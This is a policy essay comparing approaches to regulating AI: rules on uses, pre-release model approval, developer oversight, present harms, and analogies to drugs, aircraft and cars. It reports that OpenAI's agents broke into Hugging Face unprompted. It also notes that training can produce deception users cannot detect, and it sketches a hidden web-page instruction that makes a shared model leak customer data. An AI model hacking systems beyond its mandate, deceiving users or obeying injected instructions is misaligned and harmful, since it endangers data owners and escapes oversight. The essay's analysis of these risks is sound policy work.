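Existing law covers many uses of AI. The Cato Institute notes that attorneys general in states including New Jersey and California can punish misuse of AI under state laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection. ICLE's *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* adds negligence and product liability. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, also for Cato, Huddleston (2026) wants narrow rules on specific applications to fill any remaining gaps. Huddleston thinks that presuming in 2026 to know where AI is headed is like presuming in 1996 to know where the internet was headed.

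The problem with existing law is that it mostly takes effect only after harm has occurred. Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025), in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, examined areas such as housing, employment, insurance and lending, and found that many existing laws apply to AI. For example, a bank that uses AI to refuse a loan must still give specific reasons. But states' general consumer laws don't usually require a company to audit its system or assess the risks beforehand. That may be tolerable for a refused loan, since a court can award compensation, but compensation would be little use after a pandemic.

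Some harms also involve no user for the law to regulate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any customer telling them to, and an electric motor can't act on its own like that. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive can arise during training, and that users, who may be its victims, will generally be unable to detect it.

In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues for treating AI more like a person than a motor. Everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes acts and assigns liability for harm. Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded several technology companies, thinks conduct that is illegal for a human should stay illegal when an AI carries it out. Stoica would also have independent assessors continuously examine how systems behave in the real world, with tests before release serving only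 as a baseline.

This argument is better than Ng's because it would make someone responsible for a rogue agent. But it gives up much of the original position, because to catch OpenAI's agents in time, Stoica's assessors would have had to work inside the company, on a model it never meant to release. Punishment also works differently on people than on AI agents, since people usually fear prison and can't copy themselves.

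A rule on uses can easily become a rule on models. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* found that roughly three-quarters of the state AI bills it examined focus on uses. But it warns that an anti-fraud law making developers liable for their customers' fraud would force them to change how they build their models. Ng objects to that kind of liability, and says a pencil maker can't guarantee that nobody will use its pencils to write illegal speech. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended SB 1047's more limited form of liability in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, replying that we take such lawsuits for granted with cars, aeroplanes and medicine.

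### Regulate the model before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early case for regulating models before release. It described three problems that rules on particular uses would miss: a model can have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse, and its abilities can spread quickly to people no regulator can reach.

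The paper illustrates the third problem with Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the model's weights, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 turning LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT. They later took their model offline, partly over safety concerns, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed public.

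Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed safety standards, registration of frontier developers, and perhaps a licence to release or even develop a model. They also suggested avoiding large jumps in ability between model generations, three years before a bill to limit the pace of progress came before Congress.

One flaw in a model can also affect every product built on it. Suppose 5,000 companies use the same model, and a hidden instruction on a web page can make it reveal customers' data. A regulator of uses would have to deal with 5,000 products, whereas the developer might be able to fix the flaw once. Ritchie and colleagues compare this concentration of risk to that in the largest banks, which governments regulate directly for similar reasons.

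More recent proposals keep the same idea. Belfield would let only developers under government oversight train potentially risky frontier systems, and might make access to the newest chips conditional on accepting that oversight. ARI (2026) considers the technology too consequential for a laissez-faire approach, and argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is true of the American statutes, though the EU's AI Act comes closer to such a requirement.

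But a test before release may not show that a general-purpose model is safe. Stoica asks how anyone could predict what a model will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues themselves call it nearly impossible to test a model for every task it might be good at. Years after the release of GPT-3, a user found that the nonsense word "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Other users found that models solved problems much better if told to reason step by step. An official who had approved those models before release would have known less about them than the approval implied.

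*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model for approval by an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could slow progress across the whole economy. It adds that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't survive a delay.

An incomplete test can still be worthwhile if it catches some dangerous models. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their assessments when they learn something new after release. Nobody can recall published weights, so it would make sense to require much stronger evidence of safety before a developer releases them than before it opens a hosted service.

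Cato's objection is more political. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) expects an approval agency to favour established companies and punish politically unpopular ones. But he thinks the White House's informal system may be even worse, because the FDA at least has to give technical reasons and follow a process that Congress can oversee. He wants Congress to pass a statute with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks, which is much closer to Anderljung and colleagues' position than the slogan "regulate uses" suggests.

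### Regulate the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation. They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators therefore lose a way to anticipate advances. While progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, they could track the resources going into a run and roughly predict the advance it would bring.

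They also argue, more interestingly, that some risks don't come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, a new employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or executives might quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such theft and sabotage. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be an excellent agent with no secret information about pathogens, and the other a weak model that has such information. Testing each separately could miss the danger of letting the first query the second.

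Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult when a developer adjusts its models constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report major new capabilities at regular intervals and, between those reports, disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whatever they call the result. Their proposal is compatible with the argument in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems (2026)* that lawmakers should revise or abandon a legal boundary that no longer matches real differences in control or responsibility.

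In the weeks before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of warning signs that an internal team had noticed. This failure supports the case for regulating developers, because a rule about the model's abilities would not have made the leaders and the team talk to each other. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function (2023)* had already warned that these companies did not follow best practices in risk management.

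Companies might try to avoid such a rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this, since banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch.

A more serious difficulty is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below any spending threshold. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth (2025)* models a future in which extra computation brings diminishing returns, so cheap models gradually catch up with expensive ones. A rule for companies that spend $1 billion a year would not cover a start-up that spent $20 million on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

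Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They reply that the leading companies will still create distinctive risks that society needs to understand, and that governments should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. That seems right but incomplete. Watching the leading companies could give everyone else some warning of what cheaper models will soon be able to do, but the warning would help only if somebody used the time to prepare.

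California's SB 27 combines a spending test for the company with a compute threshold for its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested such a combination as a possible intermediate step.

### Put present harms first

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and concluded that AI's real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing" (as Ritchie and colleagues recount). The committee prioritized issues such as biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of large technology companies.

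People who hold this view today can point to documented harms. The Biden administration estimated that rent-setting software cost tenants in the affected homes an average of $70 a month, or about $3.8 billion in total in 2023, according to Brennen and colleagues. These tenants have little power because they can't see how the software works, and a competition lawsuit usually requires proof of an agreement, but landlords who follow the same software may never have spoken to one another. Most states forbid insurers to use a customer's religion but let them use other data that predicts it.

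On this view, a government with limited time and money should first help people who are already losing their homes, jobs or savings, especially those who can't protect themselves. The Global Index found that governments neglect human harms, which gives this view some support.

But a government can't wait for well-documented victims if the first case might be a catastrophe. Poor people would probably suffer most in a pandemic too, and patients would suffer if an agent shut down a hospital's network. Frontier models have also begun to cause documented harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents from May and June 2026 that came to light after the Hugging Face hack, including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

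Supporters can reply that prioritising present harms doesn't mean ignoring everything else. Anderljung and colleagues agree that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and see frontier rules as an addition. Sceptics can answer that tenants and job applicants have heard this assurance before, and that broad protections against algorithmic discrimination still collapsed in 2026.

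Frontier laws probably didn't cause that collapse, because states passed so few of them. The two kinds of rule also don't compete much for staff, since investigating housing discrimination and testing AI models' hacking skills require very different training. They do compete for legislators' time, but so far chatbots have taken up far more of it than frontier models.

### Medicines, aircraft and cars

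Ritchie and colleagues point out in reply to Ng that governments often regulate a dangerous technology at several stages. They give medicines and aircraft as examples, and cars are another.

| | Design | Production | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Companies test a drug on people and need approval to sell it | Inspectors check factories | Doctors prescribe the drug, and patients may not resell it |
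| Aircraft | Regulators certify each type of aircraft, and its engines separately | Regulators approve the manufacturer's production system | Airlines maintain the aircraft, and pilots need licences |
| Cars | US manufacturers certify their own designs against federal standards, while the EU requires approval | Regulators check whether cars meet the standards and can order recalls | Drivers need licences and must obey traffic laws |

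Aircraft engines complicate Ng's argument because they are motors that are themselves regulated. Regulators can set sensible tests for them, such as whether an engine survives hitting a bird, because they know the engine will have to keep an aircraft in the air. Nobody knows all the jobs that a general-purpose model will do. The comparison shows that the law can regulate a component, but not how to test one that has no fixed purpose.

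Medicines are an even worse match. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically. Carpenter (2024) and Ezell give several reasons:

- **The product is hard to define.** A pill has a fixed formula and dose, while a developer can change a model or connect it to new tools.
- **Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms.** A drug trial can compare how many patients recover with and without the drug. There is no similar way to count AI catastrophes that haven't happened.
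- **The risk may spread.** A pill's side effects mostly stay with the person who took it, but a stolen model can end up anywhere.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a pill already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later. A bank can suddenly become dangerous if its internal controls fail, and they think AI developers are more like banks.

One lesson from regulating medicines does apply to AI. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can't sell a drug without evidence will pay for the research, whereas a rich technology company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. An approval rule might similarly push developers to invent better safety tests, but they could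 instead learn to pass whatever weak tests existed when the rule began.

The American system for cars may be more practical for hosted AI services. The government publishes minimum standards, the manufacturer certifies that its cars meet them and starts selling, and the regulator can order a recall. AI developers would not have to wait for approval, but they couldn't choose their own standards. A recall would come too late for published weights, so an approval system like the one for aircraft would fit them better.

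### Do consumer rules prepare the way for frontier rules?

Consumer rules could give agencies, auditors and courts experience they will need for frontier AI. American drug law is an encouraging precedent. In 1906 Congress passed a law on food and drug labels, and the Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA, enforced it. According to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, the bureau tested Clark Stanley's snake oil in 1916 and found it was mainly mineral oil. Stanley was fined $20. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

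So an agency that started by policing misleading labels did eventually review products before release. But this took 32 years, and Congress acted only after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people.

California provides the best current evidence from AI. Its Attorney General enforces both the chatbot laws and SB 53, and his lawyers can apply much of what they know about misleading claims and internal company documents to either kind of case.

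Audits are set to begin in the reverse of the order the theory predicts. Illinois's frontier audits begin in 2028, a year before the first audits of existing chatbots are due under Adam's Law, so any early lessons will probably pass from frontier auditors to chatbot auditors. The European Commission's AI Office likewise started with general-purpose models and later got a larger role in supervising the products built on them. Britain's AI Security Institute learned to test frontier models without a consumer AI law under which to gain experience first.

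Case law might eventually help. If a court decides how carefully OpenAI should have tested ChatGPT's conversations about suicide, lawyers could cite that decision in a dispute over how carefully the company should have contained an AI agent. No court appears to have used a chatbot case this way yet. It is therefore fairly plausible that consumer rules help prosecutors and judges, but there is little evidence that the rules produce people who can test a frontier model.

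### Do consumer rules create false reassurance?

A parent who hears that California has passed an AI safety law might assume that officials also check whether new models can help build weapons. No survey or experiment seems to have tested whether people make this mistake.

The best-known warning of this kind came when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier bill. He wrote that it "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Lovely discusses the veto in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. Newsom was predicting how the public would react, and one could make the same prediction about almost any law that deals with only part of a problem.

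If chatbot laws made legislators feel that they had dealt with AI safety, states with such laws should be less likely to regulate frontier developers. California and New York don't fit this pattern, since each enacted both kinds of law in 2025. Nebraska fits it better, because it passed a chatbot law but not its frontier bill, though lobbying or a lack of time could explain that equally well. Three states are also far too few to settle the question.

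A researcher could cheaply test whether chatbot laws give the public false reassurance about powerful AI models. Half of the participants would read a news story about a new chatbot law, and the other half would read an unrelated one. Everyone would then say whether they thought the most powerful AI models already needed government approval before release. If more people in the first group said yes, that would be some evidence of false reassurance.
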